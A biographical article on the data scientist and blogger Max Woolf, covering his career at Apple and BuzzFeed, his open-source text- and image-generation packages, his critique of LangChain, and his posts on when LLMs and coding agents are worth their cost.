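# Max Woolf: career, open-source tools and writing on large language models

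## Education, employment and the minimaxir blog

Max Woolf is a data scientist in San Francisco who publishes open-source software and a long-running blog, both under the name minimaxir. He now writes mostly about generative AI. He typically picks a practical question, runs the experiment himself and puts the code online. In 2025 he wrote that he had little use for AI systems that write and run code by themselves, but by early 2026 his own tests had changed his mind. A different Max Woolf, a senior backend engineer at the software company GitLab, has a page in its staff handbook called *Max Woolf's README*.

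Woolf often writes about large language models (LLMs) and prompts. An LLM is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text and that then produces text or code in reply to an instruction; ChatGPT runs on one. The prompt is the instruction and any accompanying material. It can be very short. In *AI Seinfeld was the peak of AI-generated content*, Woolf (2024) looked back at a parody sitcom that ran around the clock on the streaming site Twitch, and noted that the model behind it could produce an episode from the words "Write a Seinfeld episode".

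Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and companies usually charge by the token. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. The sitcom's model could handle about 4,000, including both the prompt and the finished script, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic offered in 2024, accepted 200,000 tokens of input. The show's makers used software that sent prompts to OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other programs call the company's models, and got scripts back, so they didn't run the model themselves.

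A text embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position in a space where similar texts are close together. In *Use OpenAI text embeddings with #TidyTuesday horror movie descriptions*, the data scientist Julia Silge turned each film's description into 1,536 numbers, one for each dimension of the space. Embedding models are technically LLMs too, as Woolf (2025) explained in *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often*. Where an ordinary LLM would score candidates for the next token, an embedding model outputs the list of numbers.

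### From Apple to BuzzFeed

Woolf (2017) described his education and first job in *Leaving Apple Inc*, a post dated 4 May 2017. He graduated with university honors from Carnegie Mellon University, where he studied at the Tepper School of Business with a focus on computing and information technology and a minor in statistics. He doesn't give his graduation year, but 2012 is a fair guess, because he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area for his first job after graduating and had worked there for about five years by the time of the post.

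Woolf got that first job through his comments on articles on TechCrunch, a technology news site. A manager at Apple had been following them and emailed him at the end of his senior year to invite him for an interview. He worked as a software quality assurance (QA) engineer on Apple's Applications team in Cupertino until he resigned in late April 2017.

In a February 2026 post on coding agents, Woolf described this as five years of "black box" work. A black-box tester tries ordinary and unusual inputs without seeing the program's source code. The tester reports where the program behaves differently than it should, and someone with access to the code then has to find the cause. In 2026 Woolf used the same skills on software that an AI had written for him.

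Woolf says he enjoyed the work at Apple, but after a few years his technical skills had stopped growing. He applied for a transfer to another department, ideally to do data analysis or software engineering, but got no replies. He also found it hard to prove his ability outside the company without a computer science degree. He quit without a new job lined up.

Woolf started as a data scientist at BuzzFeed, the online media company, between May and October 2017. He was still looking for a job in early May of that year, and *Things About Real-World Data Science Not Discussed In MOOCs and Thought Pieces* (Woolf, 2018), published in October 2018, says he had been in the role "for over a year". The job he described there was less glamorous than the online courses of the time suggested. Building a statistical model was a small part of it and often the easiest. The rest was database queries, spreadsheets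 for colleagues who wanted a report quickly, code review, and the awkward work of getting a model to run reliably once the public depended on it. He also argued that a weaker model can be the better choice if it runs faster, or if a manager can see why it produces its results.

His stranger BuzzFeed projects included AI-generated art quizzes and a set of fake boyfriends, according to the notes to The Gradient's *Max Woolf* (June 2022), a podcast episode in which Daniel Bashir interviewed him. Woolf made the boyfriends with StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company Nvidia. StyleGAN trains two neural networks against each other. One produces pictures, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. With enough training on photographs of faces, the first network can produce convincing portraits of people who don't exist.

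His title was still Data Scientist at that point, but by May 2025 it was Senior Data Scientist, and much of the work he described by then involved LLMs. In one project, BuzzFeed's site curators had drawn up a new scheme of categories and subcategories for thousands of articles. No article had a label yet, so Woolf could not use the usual method of training a classifier on labelled examples. Instead, he wrote a script that sent each article's details and the whole scheme to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the API and asked for the best match. Another script gave titles and descriptions to hundreds of clusters of similar articles, based on five articles from each cluster. A third used the BuzzFeed style guide to answer writers' grammar questions and cited the rules it had used. A first working version of each took him an hour or two. He reports that the labels were appropriate and the citations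 accurate in testing, but he gives no error rates. He also used text embeddings at BuzzFeed to find similar articles and build recommendation models.

It is unconfirmed whether Woolf still works there in December 2026. In the February 2026 post he mentions his coworkers and his job as a data scientist but doesn't name the company, so May 2025 is the latest date for which his employment there is confirmed.

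### The blog before and after LLMs

Woolf began blogging about technical subjects while he was at Apple, mainly to get a better job. The blog let him show that he could program and gave him an excuse to learn tools his courses hadn't covered, such as the programming language Python and the charting library ggplot2. By Woolf's account, his posts often topped Reddit and Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, and drew hundreds of thousands of page views. The Washington Post and BuzzFeed cited his work. But most of the recruiters he spoke to had never looked at the blog or his code, even though both were prominent on his résumé. He responded by moving away from quirky subjects and toward practical analysis that an employer might pay for.

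Woolf's early posts were mostly about how people behave online. In February 2014 he downloaded all 1,265,114 submissions to Hacker News and found that the hour of posting made little difference to how many posts went viral. That July, *Impact of the New Show HN Section on Show HN Submissions* (Woolf, 2014) examined what happened when the site gave people's own projects a separate page. Submissions of these projects rose from 19.13 to 53.44 a day, while the share that reached the front page, which he counted as getting 10 points, fell from 19.33% to 16.37%. The lower share is weak evidence of a decline in quality, because his "after" period lasted at most eleven days and included the opening rush. Since submissions nearly tripled, the number of successful projects per day must also have risen. Woolf wrote that it would take longer to see whether the decline in quality continued.

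Other posts covered a wider range of subjects. *How to Analyze Every Reddit Submission and Comment, in Seconds, for Free* (Woolf, 2015) showed readers how to search hundreds of millions of Reddit posts with BigQuery, Google's service for querying very large datasets. Two months earlier, in August 2015, Woolf had plotted a map of New York City from taxi locations alone, expecting a million small dots to trace the streets. He also asked whether *The Lorax*, a 1972 television special, was really the best movie ever, with earnings of $1.2 billion, and whether cute things also make people go "YAAASS" (apparently there is little relationship). In October 2019, he was still writing about ordinary data, such as flights between San Francisco and New York in *Visualizing Airline Flight Characteristics Between SFO and JFK* (Woolf, 2019).

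Woolf was already publishing his data and code in 2014. The Hacker News post ends with links to a spreadsheet of the results, the code for every chart, and a file of about 20,000 submissions. He writes on his GitHub sponsorship page, *Become a sponsor to Max Woolf*, that he does this because popular data analysis rarely comes with its data or methods, so nobody else can check the conclusions. Once he took up LLMs, he also began publishing prompts. His May 2025 post links to logs of his conversations with Claude, and the February 2026 post links to prompts he gave a coding agent. Readers can't repeat the experiments from the finished code alone, because a change in a prompt's wording can change what a model produces.

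### An example: predicting film ratings

*Predicting Average IMDb Movie Ratings Using Text Embeddings of Movie Metadata*, posted on 30 June 2025, takes its problem from a Reddit post (Woolf, 2025). A job applicant had asked why a company rejected their take-home assignment, which was to predict a film's average user rating from the public datasets of the film site IMDb. The applicant had used a neural network, and other data scientists objected that nobody can explain how such a model reaches its answers. Woolf pointed out that the assignment required only predictions, and he wondered how well one could predict ratings by giving an LLM all the information about a film.

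Woolf took every film and television movie with at least 30 user votes, about 242,000 in all. The public data includes title, year, running time, genres, cast and crew, but no budget, plot summary or production company. He left out the number of votes because it reflects a film's popularity more than the film itself.

The cast was the hard part to convert into numbers, so Woolf wrote out each film as a short structured document, with the cast in billing order, and ran the documents through gte-modernbert-base, an embedding model from Alibaba that turned each one into a list of 768 numbers. This took 21 minutes on a rented graphics processor and cost about ten cents. A common alternative gives every actor a column, with a 1 if the actor appears in the film and a 0 otherwise. That would have required 624,000 columns, far more than the number of films, and lost the billing order, which helps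 show who matters in a film.

To see what the numbers had captured, he measured how similar pairs of films were by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. Since Woolf had already scaled every list to length 1, the denominator is 1 and only the multiplication in the numerator remains. Comparing one film with all the others takes little computation at this scale. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Woolf's calculation, from another post, that 32,254 embeddings of this length take 94.49 MB of memory. At the same rate, the film collection needs about 0.7 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

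The results were mixed. The closest matches for the first *Lord of the Rings* film were its two sequels, with similarity scores of 0.922 and 0.92, and all three *Hobbit* films were in the top ten. For Disney's *Frozen*, the sequel came first, but most of the other top matches were unrelated films also called *Frozen*, because titles heavily influenced the embeddings.

For the predictions themselves he set aside 20,000 films as a test and trained models on the rest. He scored them by mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gap between the real rating y and the predicted rating ŷ over the n test films:

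MSE = (1/n) Σ (y − ŷ)²

A lower MSE is better. The simplest model predicts the average rating for every film. Linear regression multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. A support vector machine can fit more complicated patterns, as can the small neural network Woolf built, which has 529,000 adjustable values. Last, he trained a tiny LLM with 5 million adjustable values from scratch on the film documents, without the ready-made embeddings. The right-hand column shows the square root of the MSE, which is roughly the typical error in points on IMDb's ten-point scale.

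| Method | Test MSE | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for every film | 1.637 | 1.28 |
| Linear regression on embeddings | 1.187 | 1.09 |
| The Reddit applicant's neural network | 1.096 | 1.05 |
| Support vector machine on embeddings | 1.087 | 1.04 |
| Neural network on embeddings | 1.074 | 1.04 |
| Small LLM trained from scratch | 1.026 | 1.01 |

Woolf had expected the neural network trained on embeddings to perform best, because the embedding model had been trained on so much text from the internet. He had also worried that this text might include information about a film's awards, which could in effect give away the answer. The LLM with the best score in the table was trained from scratch on only the film documents, so leaked knowledge can't explain its result.

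The gains are small, though. The best model is still off by about one point, and it improves on the applicant's original by only 0.03 to 0.04 points, on what Woolf notes is only roughly the same data. For the two neural models he trained himself, he reports the lowest test error at any moment in training, which makes them look slightly better than they are. The small LLM scored best after four passes through the data, then got worse as it began to memorise the films it was trained on.

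Woolf called the differences undramatic and blamed this in large part on the scarce data. He published the notebooks and chart code for anyone who wants to do better. He would use traditional analysis rather than this method in a job application, to show a hiring manager what he knows. At work, he wrote, he would start with embeddings wherever possible, because at worst they give a baseline that is hard to beat.

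## Open-source tools for generating text and images

Woolf had been training small text generators for years before the film experiment, and he packaged the code so others could do the same. His first three main packages, textgenrnn, gpt-2-simple and aitextgen, let users train a model on text they chose. simpleaichat connects programs to OpenAI's chat models, and gemimg connects them to Google's image models. Several of these packages are wrappers, small packages that make an existing model or API easier to call.

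### Training a text generator

Woolf created the textgenrnn repository in the second half of 2017, according to Ecosyste.ms' listing of the project's GitHub data, *GitHub / minimaxir / textgenrnn*. The package builds on char-rnn, a design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a neural network learns to predict the next character from those before it. Most tutorials at the time had readers copy an existing program and swap in their own text file. With textgenrnn, Woolf (2018) reduced this to a few lines of Python. He also supplied a notebook for Google Colaboratory, which gives users free access to a graphics processor. One pass through 1.1 MB of Shakespeare took five to six minutes on that processor and 84 minutes on an ordinary processor.

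After 50 minutes of training, the network generated speeches with characters' names and roughly the right metre, but they made no sense ("And then shall good grave to my wife thee"). It did better with headlines. Woolf set the package to predict whole words and trained it on 40,000 Reddit titles about politics and technology, and it generated "equifax breach fallout : your salary is dead".

In February 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an LLM it had trained on web pages linked from Reddit. GPT-2 could write long stretches of coherent, grammatical English, and users could adapt it to their own text by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The programmer Neil Shepperd had published code for this, but it was awkward to use. Woolf (2019) waited months for somebody to make a convenient version, then wrote gpt-2-simple himself as a wrapper around Shepperd's code.

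The procedure, from text file to generated sample, went like this:

1. The user copied Woolf's Colaboratory notebook and ran the first cell, which installed the package.
2. A second command downloaded GPT-2. Woolf recommended the smallest version, a 500 MB file with 124 million adjustable values.
3. The user uploaded a plain text file, such as 1 MB of Shakespeare.
4. The fine-tuning command split the file into tokens and trained the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The default 1,000 steps took about 45 minutes.
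5. The program saved the new model to a folder, which the user could copy to Google Drive and run elsewhere.
6. The generate command produced up to 1,024 tokens of new text. The user could supply the opening words or ask for many samples at once.

In the package's early README on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the whole job takes five lines of code.

During step 4 the notebook printed the loss, which shows how well the model predicts the user's text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

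Loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A token the model predicted with certainty would add nothing to the loss. Woolf told users to ignore the loss's absolute value and watch its trend, because more training may not help once the loss stops falling.

In step 6 the user could also set the temperature, T, which controls how adventurous the text is. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

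pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. A higher T makes it pick low-scoring tokens more often, so the text is more surprising and more prone to nonsense.

Woolf acknowledged that even a well-trained model produced plenty of bad text, and pointed out that OpenAI's own showpiece had taken 25 tries. The largest version of GPT-2 then available, with 774 million parameters, was too big to fine-tune on the server hardware of the day. When he fine-tuned a model on 16,000 titles from the Reddit forum AskReddit, some of the output was very close to existing titles because the model had partly memorised its examples. He advised users to check that their text was new.

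aitextgen, which had reached version 0.5 by April 2021, replaced both earlier packages. PyPI's *aitextgen* page lists faster generation, lower memory use and fine-tuning of the 774-million-value model. It also supports GPT Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A user could even train a miniature GPT-2 from scratch on a home computer, which took about 25 minutes on a 2020 iMac. Woolf asked users to disclose that a machine had written their text, whether a person had selected it, and whom they were parodying. He had already complained in 2019 that people who boasted of having "trained an AI" rarely explained how.

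All three packages are now outdated. The gpt-2-simple README, mirrored on SourceForge, refers users to aitextgen, which still runs on models from 2019 to 2021. The bigger change came from chat models. After OpenAI released a cheap ChatGPT API in March 2023, a hobbyist who wanted joke headlines could describe them in a prompt instead of training a model, and Woolf's next package did not involve training.

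### LangChain and simpleaichat

By then many programmers were using ChatGPT through LangChain, a library that Harrison Chase had started. It was best known for implementing a technique called ReAct, in which the model writes a line of reasoning and names a tool to use, such as a web search. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model gives a final answer.

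Woolf (2023) attacked LangChain in a blog post that July, after BuzzFeed had assigned him to build a recipe chatbot for its food brand Tasty. The bot used retrieval-augmented generation. It compared the embedding of a user's request with those of the recipes, then put the closest recipes into the prompt for ChatGPT to discuss. Woolf spent a week on LangChain's documentation without making progress. The demos ran, but they broke when he adapted them, and once he had fixed the bugs the conversation was dull. His team went back to simpler ReAct code, and he considered the month wasted. He says the simpler code was immediately better in both accuracy and conversation, but he gives no measurements.

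His public demonstration is better evidence, because anyone can run the notebooks. He loaded 1,000 recipes and wrote a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation) telling the model to talk like a whimsical television chef. The instructions had no effect until he found the correct setting for them on an unrelated documentation page, and using that setting crashed the program. LangChain's own prompt told the model to put every reply in JSON, a strict format that programs can read, and the code worked only if the model did so. The model instead greeted the user in cheerful prose, which LangChain could not parse. When he removed the chef instructions, the bot found three suitable recipes but left out the ID numbers that the app needed.

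Woolf's wider complaint was that LangChain added layers without saving work. Its example for translating a sentence took about as much code as using OpenAI's own library, with more types of object to learn. Its prompt templates did what Python's ordinary text formatting already does. Its many integrations worked only with other LangChain code, so a project that adopted one was hard to move off LangChain. He argued that "API wrappers should at minimum reduce code complexity and cognitive load". He rejected the suggestion that he contribute fixes, saying the faults were too basic to repair without breaking existing programs.

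simpleaichat was his alternative. He had released it about a month before the post, and Willison (2023), in *simpleaichat*, called it "a very clean piece of API design". A user creates one chat object with a system prompt and then talks to it, and the object keeps the conversation's history. The package can also run several chats at once and let the model call the user's own functions. Willison picked out a trick he hadn't seen before. For one of its built-in prompts, the package limits the reply to a single token and weights the model's choices so that the token has to be a digit. A program can always read an answer like that. It can't always read JSON that a prompt has merely requested.

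Other users had similar trouble with LangChain. Within days of Woolf's post, rhm2k (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on Tools, AI and the Realities of Using LangChain* that it would resonate with anyone who had tried to build something intricate with LangChain. The software company Octomind adopted LangChain and later dropped it, but its post *why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents* is kinder than Woolf's. It says that LangChain helped while the company's needs were simple and that designing lasting abstractions around several emerging technologies is incredibly difficult. Its author admits that they would have done no better. In Microsoft's *Earning Agentic (and LangChain) Complexity* (2024), engineers who work with large customers blame the customers' timing, because too many had settled on LangChain or a multi-agent system before experimenting enough to know what they needed.

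Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, listed Woolf among LangChain's critics when it ran an interview on the framework in 2023, but it also explained why so many people started with it. LangChain covered so much that newcomers were likely to find a working guide to whatever they wanted to build. Woolf's trouble with his recipe bot is weak evidence against this, since he was an experienced engineer with unusual requirements. He would reply that beginners copy the guides and get stuck when they first try to change something, as he did.

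LangChain has changed a good deal since his test. By the time of the podcast, the company had added an expression language in which developers declare how the steps of a program fit together. By mid-2025 it also had a companion framework, LangGraph. Talk Python's *Agentic AI Workflows with LangGraph* (2025) covered it as a way to build agents, with features such as long-term memory and the ability to resume interrupted work. These additions give developers more direct control over each step, which addresses part of Woolf's complaint, but they also give beginners more to learn. His crash happened in the mid-2023 version and is poor evidence about the current one.

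### gemimg and the Nano Banana tests

In August 2025 Google announced Nano Banana, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model that creates and edits pictures from prompts. Woolf wrote in the *Open Source* section of his blog that the model's API was difficult to use, so he published a wrapper called gemimg. An early version had fewer than 400 lines of code. The wrapper encodes the user's pictures for the API, shrinks oversized ones, decodes the result and saves it to a file. It can also store the prompt inside the image file. Images generated through the API don't have the visible watermark that Google's free interfaces add, but every generated image still carries SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, according to the company's *Nano Banana image generation* page.

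Woolf (2025) tested the model in November with what he called "comically complex prompts". He cared more about whether it followed instructions than whether it made the prettiest pictures, since he could fix an ugly image with a better prompt or ordinary editing software. Several of his prompts are on the *gemimg* page on PyPI. In one, he asked for a skull-shaped pancake, then for five edits at once, including a strawberry in the left eye socket and a blackberry in the right. In another, he described three kittens by position, clothing and fur, gave one kitten's colours as numeric codes, and required each kitten's eyes to match its two fur colours. In a third, he supplied a drawing of coloured figures and asked for an oil painting of a poker game, with Taylor Swift, SpongeBob and the Mona Lisa each in the pose of the figure of a particular colour.

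Woolf reports that the model followed such prompts very accurately and usually got the intent right on the first try. He credits its text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt. The encoder comes from Google's Gemini LLM and responds well to formatted lists. He doesn't say how many images he made or how many failed, so his tests are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds. Willison noticed that the model would also readily draw trademarked characters, and expected Google to restrict this.

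However, the model could not restyle an existing photograph, for example as a Studio Ghibli cartoon, and requests to do so seemed to have no effect. The same problem spoiled attempts to move a subject from one picture into another with a very different style. The model also made frequent typos when it generated its own text, so Woolf rendered the words separately and had the model paste them in.

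Google released a stronger model, Nano Banana Pro, within days of his post. Woolf (2025) briefly feared that it had wasted months of his work, but in December he argued that the original was still worth using because Pro cost far more per image. He also lowered the cost per picture by having Pro draw a grid of different pictures in one image and then cutting it up. At the largest setting, gemimg requests a 4,096-pixel square and slices it into a four-by-four grid of 1,024-pixel pictures. All sixteen cost 24 cents, or about 1.5 cents each, which is less than making them one by one with the original model. Pro may follow the prompt less reliably across a grid, and Woolf recommends the method for experiments.

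Woolf wrote a specification for the slicing code and gave it to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which produced a working version that mixed up rows and columns in places. More specific prompts fixed that. It was a small job, but it made him more optimistic about coding agents. Google now labels the original Nano Banana a legacy model and recommends Nano Banana 2 Lite, which it describes as better, faster and cheaper, so his price comparison is out of date.

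### Maintenance and funding

Woolf had stopped updating most of these packages well before 2026. The dates and star counts below come from Good First Issue's *minimaxir repositories*, which copies GitHub's data. Those for simpleaichat come from SourcePulse's *simpleaichat by minimaxir*. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, so the count measures interest more than use.

| Package | Available from | Last commit | Stars | Source and date read |
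|---|---|---|---|---|
| textgenrnn | 2017 | 17 July 2022 | 4,938 | Good First Issue, 2 August 2026 |
| gpt-2-simple | 2019 | 22 May 2022 | 3,402 | Good First Issue, 2 August 2026 |
| aitextgen | April 2021 or earlier | 17 May 2023 | 1,841 | Good First Issue, 2 August 2026 |
| simpleaichat | June 2023 | At least a year before the reading | 3,506 | SourcePulse, April 2026 |
| gemimg | 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 357 | Good First Issue, 2 August 2026 |

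Woolf kept simpleaichat small, with few dependencies, so that he could take a break without the code failing. When he took one in 2023, a user opened an issue titled "has this been abandoned?" and others joined in. Woolf (2023) checked for a fault, found none and wrote an angry post that November about the pressure on unpaid maintainers. He said he had stopped releasing one-off projects and models because he couldn't support them for years afterwards. Keeping simpleaichat small limits what can go wrong inside it, but it still depends on an API that OpenAI can change. By August 2025 the project had gone a year without a merged contribution, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / minimaxir / simpleaichat issue stats*.

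Woolf asks for donations through Patreon and GitHub Sponsors. In the READMEs for aitextgen and gemimg, he promises that money given through Patreon will go to "good creative use", and he tells GitHub sponsors that their money will help him take his data analysis and AI tools further. Donations had evidently not replaced his wages by November 2023, when he wrote that he would gladly leave his job for open-source work if it paid an equivalent salary. The only way he saw to do this was to raise venture capital, as LangChain had.

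## His case for using LLMs sparingly, and his analyses of their cost

Woolf had been building text-generation tools for about a decade when he noticed, to his surprise, that he used LLMs less than people assume engineers do. *As an Experienced LLM User, I Actually Don't Use Generative LLMs Often* (Woolf, 2025) describes which tasks he gave to LLMs, which he did himself, and why he avoided coding agents, which are LLMs that write, run and revise code over many steps. Cost was one reason he avoided them. By 2026 he was paying for an agent himself, and he wrote three posts about what LLMs cost.

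### The jobs he gave to LLMs

Woolf preferred to use LLMs through the pages that AI companies provide for developers, where he could write his own system prompt and set the temperature. He never used ChatGPT's website. He found that rules, such as a ban on the word "delve", tended to work better in the system prompt than in an ordinary message. He kept the temperature at zero, or at 0.2 to 0.3 when he wanted a little variety. He suspected that the usual default of 1.0 makes models produce more false statements, but offered this only as a theory.

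He also relied on prompt engineering, or wording a prompt to get a particular result, although he wrote that nobody in the field was happy about it. In January 2025 he had tried a crude version, repeatedly telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "write better code". He had also tried offering a model money. By May he had concluded that both tricks measurably improved the output and made the model follow the original prompt more closely.

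He also used the first trick on a real problem, recording detailed measurements in a database while he trained a model. This required a kind of add-on that few programmers had published. Claude's first attempt saved the measurements in batches, so that training would not keep pausing to write to disk. Woolf then asked twice for better code, and Claude reused the database connection and put the measurements in a single column that could hold any number of them. It was a lot of code, and Woolf thought it unlikely to work without testing in a real training run. But he valued its ideas and thought fixing it would be faster than starting from scratch.

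Smaller requests went more smoothly. Claude wrote regular expressions (patterns for searching text), which saved Woolf hours. It also wrote code to fill the left half of a picture with one image and the right half with four others. The code was mostly correct and easy to test. His quick BuzzFeed scripts got him 80% of the way to a working solution, but the remaining 20% took longer. He told coworkers to have a person check any answer that looked odd.

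### The jobs he kept for himself

Woolf did not let LLMs write his blog. Even when he gave a model examples of his posts, the output read more like dialogue from a Marvel film than his own writing. He did use Claude as a critic, giving it a nearly finished draft and asking it to write five comments as a cynical Hacker News reader. For the May post, Claude wrote that his BuzzFeed examples were too simple and no more innovative than older language-processing methods. In response, Woolf added an explanation of why the older methods would have been slower. He liked that the comments exposed weak arguments without telling him what to write.

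He didn't want a chatbot for company either. He accepted that many people do, but found it hard to be friends with something trained to be friendly that also "habitually lies".

LLMs were also less useful for the data analysis that filled most of his working day. He handled tables with polars, a fairly new Python library, and the models kept producing nonexistent polars functions based on those in pandas, an older and more common library. He then had to search the documentation to find out which functions existed. Having a model run the analysis would have cost too much at the scale of his data. He made his charts in the programming language R with methods he had not changed since 2017, and his slowest task there was judging whether the dots were the right size for a human reader.

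GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, distracted Woolf because every suggestion made him stop writing to review it. He judged that it had no net effect on his productivity, and it cost much more than occasionally asking an LLM a question.

### Three objections to agents

In February 2026 Woolf summed up his earlier case against agents: they were unpredictable and expensive, and the hype far exceeded the results he had seen. He had explained his reasoning for each point in the May 2025 post.

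Woolf worried about unpredictability because he felt responsible for his code. He thought "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets an agent write it, could get him 80% of the way. He considered that good enough for a personal app or one released with a clear warning, but unprofessional for serious software, because he could only stand by code he fully understood. He conceded that agents check their own work and can read a whole project, which in theory should make them more reliable than a chatbot.

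Woolf had heard stories of people who accidentally spent hundreds of dollars and still didn't have a solution, which he called gambling with code generation.

The hype bothered him because he saw little that was new. He argued that agents were a rebranding of the tool use that the ReAct paper had popularised in 2022, and that they enabled no uses that weren't already possible when LangChain first appeared. He welcomed MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, as an improvement on earlier methods, but said he had found no novel use for agents, "not then and not now".

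This last argument is the weakest, because a tool can be worth having if it does an old job reliably. Woolf wrote that longer inputs and better adherence to prompts had made agents more reliable. He also wrote that he had little desire even to experiment with coding agents, so his evidence on the other two points was mostly second-hand, and an enthusiast could fairly have told him to try one.

In May 2025 Woolf left room to be persuaded, writing only that a post on Hacker News might completely change his mind. By February 2026 he recalled a stricter condition, that he would accept agents if LLMs improved enough to answer all his concerns and agents became more dependable. He had begun to see that condition met in his own tests in November 2025.

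### Authorship and ethics

Woolf began the May 2025 post by saying he was drafting a personal ethics statement on generative AI, because he took part in it despite having criticised several aspects of it. He wrote in the post that he would not publish an LLM's articles under his name, even if it could imitate his style, because that would misrepresent who had written them. This is consistent with his request that aitextgen users disclose machine-written text.

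Woolf applied a different standard to code. When he asked several LLMs to find and fix problems in gemimg in 2025, he wrote that he had "no moral objection" because any improvement would benefit the package's users.

He was also tired of the public argument over LLMs, in which, by his account, even the neutral remark that they have some uses could bring a barrage of harassment. He disagreed with Ed Zitron, a critic who expects the industry to fail because he thinks LLMs have no use that could pay for them. Woolf thought that AI companies might never repay their investors, but that LLMs were useful anyway. If OpenAI collapsed, people could still run open models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, and the firms hosting them could make money on each request.

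### Hy3 and prompt caching

A year later, Woolf (2026) studied those prices closely in *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings*, where he tried to explain why a model he had never heard of was so widely used. OpenRouter gives programs access to most LLMs through one API and publishes how many tokens each model handles. On 25 May 2026, two Chinese models led its rankings, each more than 50% ahead of Claude. They were DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was cheap and well known, and a preview of Hy3, from the technology company Tencent. In informal tests, Woolf found Hy3 about as good as other Chinese models and much worse than the best American ones.

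Its list price was low, at $0.066 per million input tokens compared with $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But few users pay the list price for all their input, because of prompt caching.

An LLM API keeps no memory between calls, so an agent has to send the entire conversation again at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each later call adds 2,000. The first five calls contain 10,000, 12,000, 14,000, 16,000 and 18,000 tokens, for a total of 70,000, of which only 18,000 are new. At $5 per million tokens, the launch price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the input costs 35 cents.

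With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the earlier text and charges less to reuse it. Sol's cached price was $0.50 per million tokens. The new tokens then cost 9 cents and the 52,000 repeated ones cost 2.6 cents, so the bill falls to 11.6 cents. Longer sessions save more because after 50 such calls, about 96% of the input is repeated.

The average price per input token is

effective price = p(1 − h) + cph

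where p is the list price, c is the fraction of it charged for cached tokens, and h is the share of input that comes from the cache. In the example p is $5, c is 0.1 and h is 0.74, which gives $1.66 per million.

OpenRouter reported an effective price of $0.034 for Hy3. SiliconFlow, the only company offering the model there, charged 44% of the list price for cached tokens. Woolf doesn't give h, but one can calculate it from his figures:

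0.034 = 0.066(1 − h) + 0.44 × 0.066h, so h ≈ 0.87

About 87% of Hy3's input was therefore cached. When DeepSeek ran V4 Flash itself, it charged 2% of its regular input price for cached tokens, and its effective price was $0.018, about half of Hy3's. If DeepSeek's launch price of $0.14 still applied, about 89% of its input was cached, almost the same share as Hy3's. Its effective price was lower because its cached tokens were cheaper. At a 2% cache rate, Hy3 would have cost about one cent per million input tokens.

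Woolf noted that DeepSeek's price was low, but its policy on OpenRouter allowed it to train on users' prompts, which some customers could not accept. He also called reluctance to send data and payment details to a Chinese company a legitimate concern.

He still couldn't explain Hy3's popularity. The model had been free until about 8 May, but usage held up after people had to pay for it. He guessed that one large app, unconnected to Tencent, was using it to process data. The top five apps that OpenRouter listed accounted for less than 1% of Hy3's activity, so his guess can be right only if the app was missing from that list.

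### Quota resets

Instead of paying by the token, agent users can buy a subscription with usage limits. Woolf considered this the best value for anyone who consistently used up the allowance. The flat fee also removes much of the danger he described in 2025, because users can't accidentally run up a bill for hundreds of dollars.

Woolf had subscribed to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for $20 a month, then moved to the $100 plan because he kept reaching the limits. Woolf (2026) complained in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* that he was getting too much free usage. OpenAI restored every user's weekly allowance six times between 9 and 17 July. It also gave out two resets that users could save for up to 30 days.

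A week of the $100 plan is worth about $25 to someone who uses all of it, but a reset is worth much less to someone who has used little of that week's allowance. Woolf had at least half of his left at most of the resets, so he felt he had wasted about $12 each time. He had already set phone reminders for the scheduled resets. He was now also rushing to invent projects before the next unscheduled one, and he admitted that he might need a break.

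The reset dates are documented, but the motive is Woolf's speculation. His "cynical take" was that OpenAI wanted to stop heavy users from running out of usage and trying a rival. Several competitors had released models that month, including Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. Someone replying to xe in *Official weekly reset announcements*, on OpenAI's community forum, gave a more ordinary explanation: resets usually mark milestones such as user growth or a product anniversary. Woolf noted that companies also often use them to make up for technical faults. The timing fits his theory, but OpenAI had also just launched GPT-5.6, which might have prompted resets anyway.

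### The price cuts of 2026

Prices fell sharply that autumn. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) listed the changes from June to September. The table compares the first and last prices he gives for each model family, in dollars per million tokens.

| Family | Earlier model: input / output / cached | Later model: input / output / cached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: 1 / 6 / 0.10 | GPT-6 Luna: 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
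| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5 / 30 / 0.50 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 2 / 10 / 0.10 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 5: 5 / 25 / 0.50 | Opus 5.5: 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5: 10 / 50 / 1 | Fable 5.1: 10 / 50 / 0.25 |

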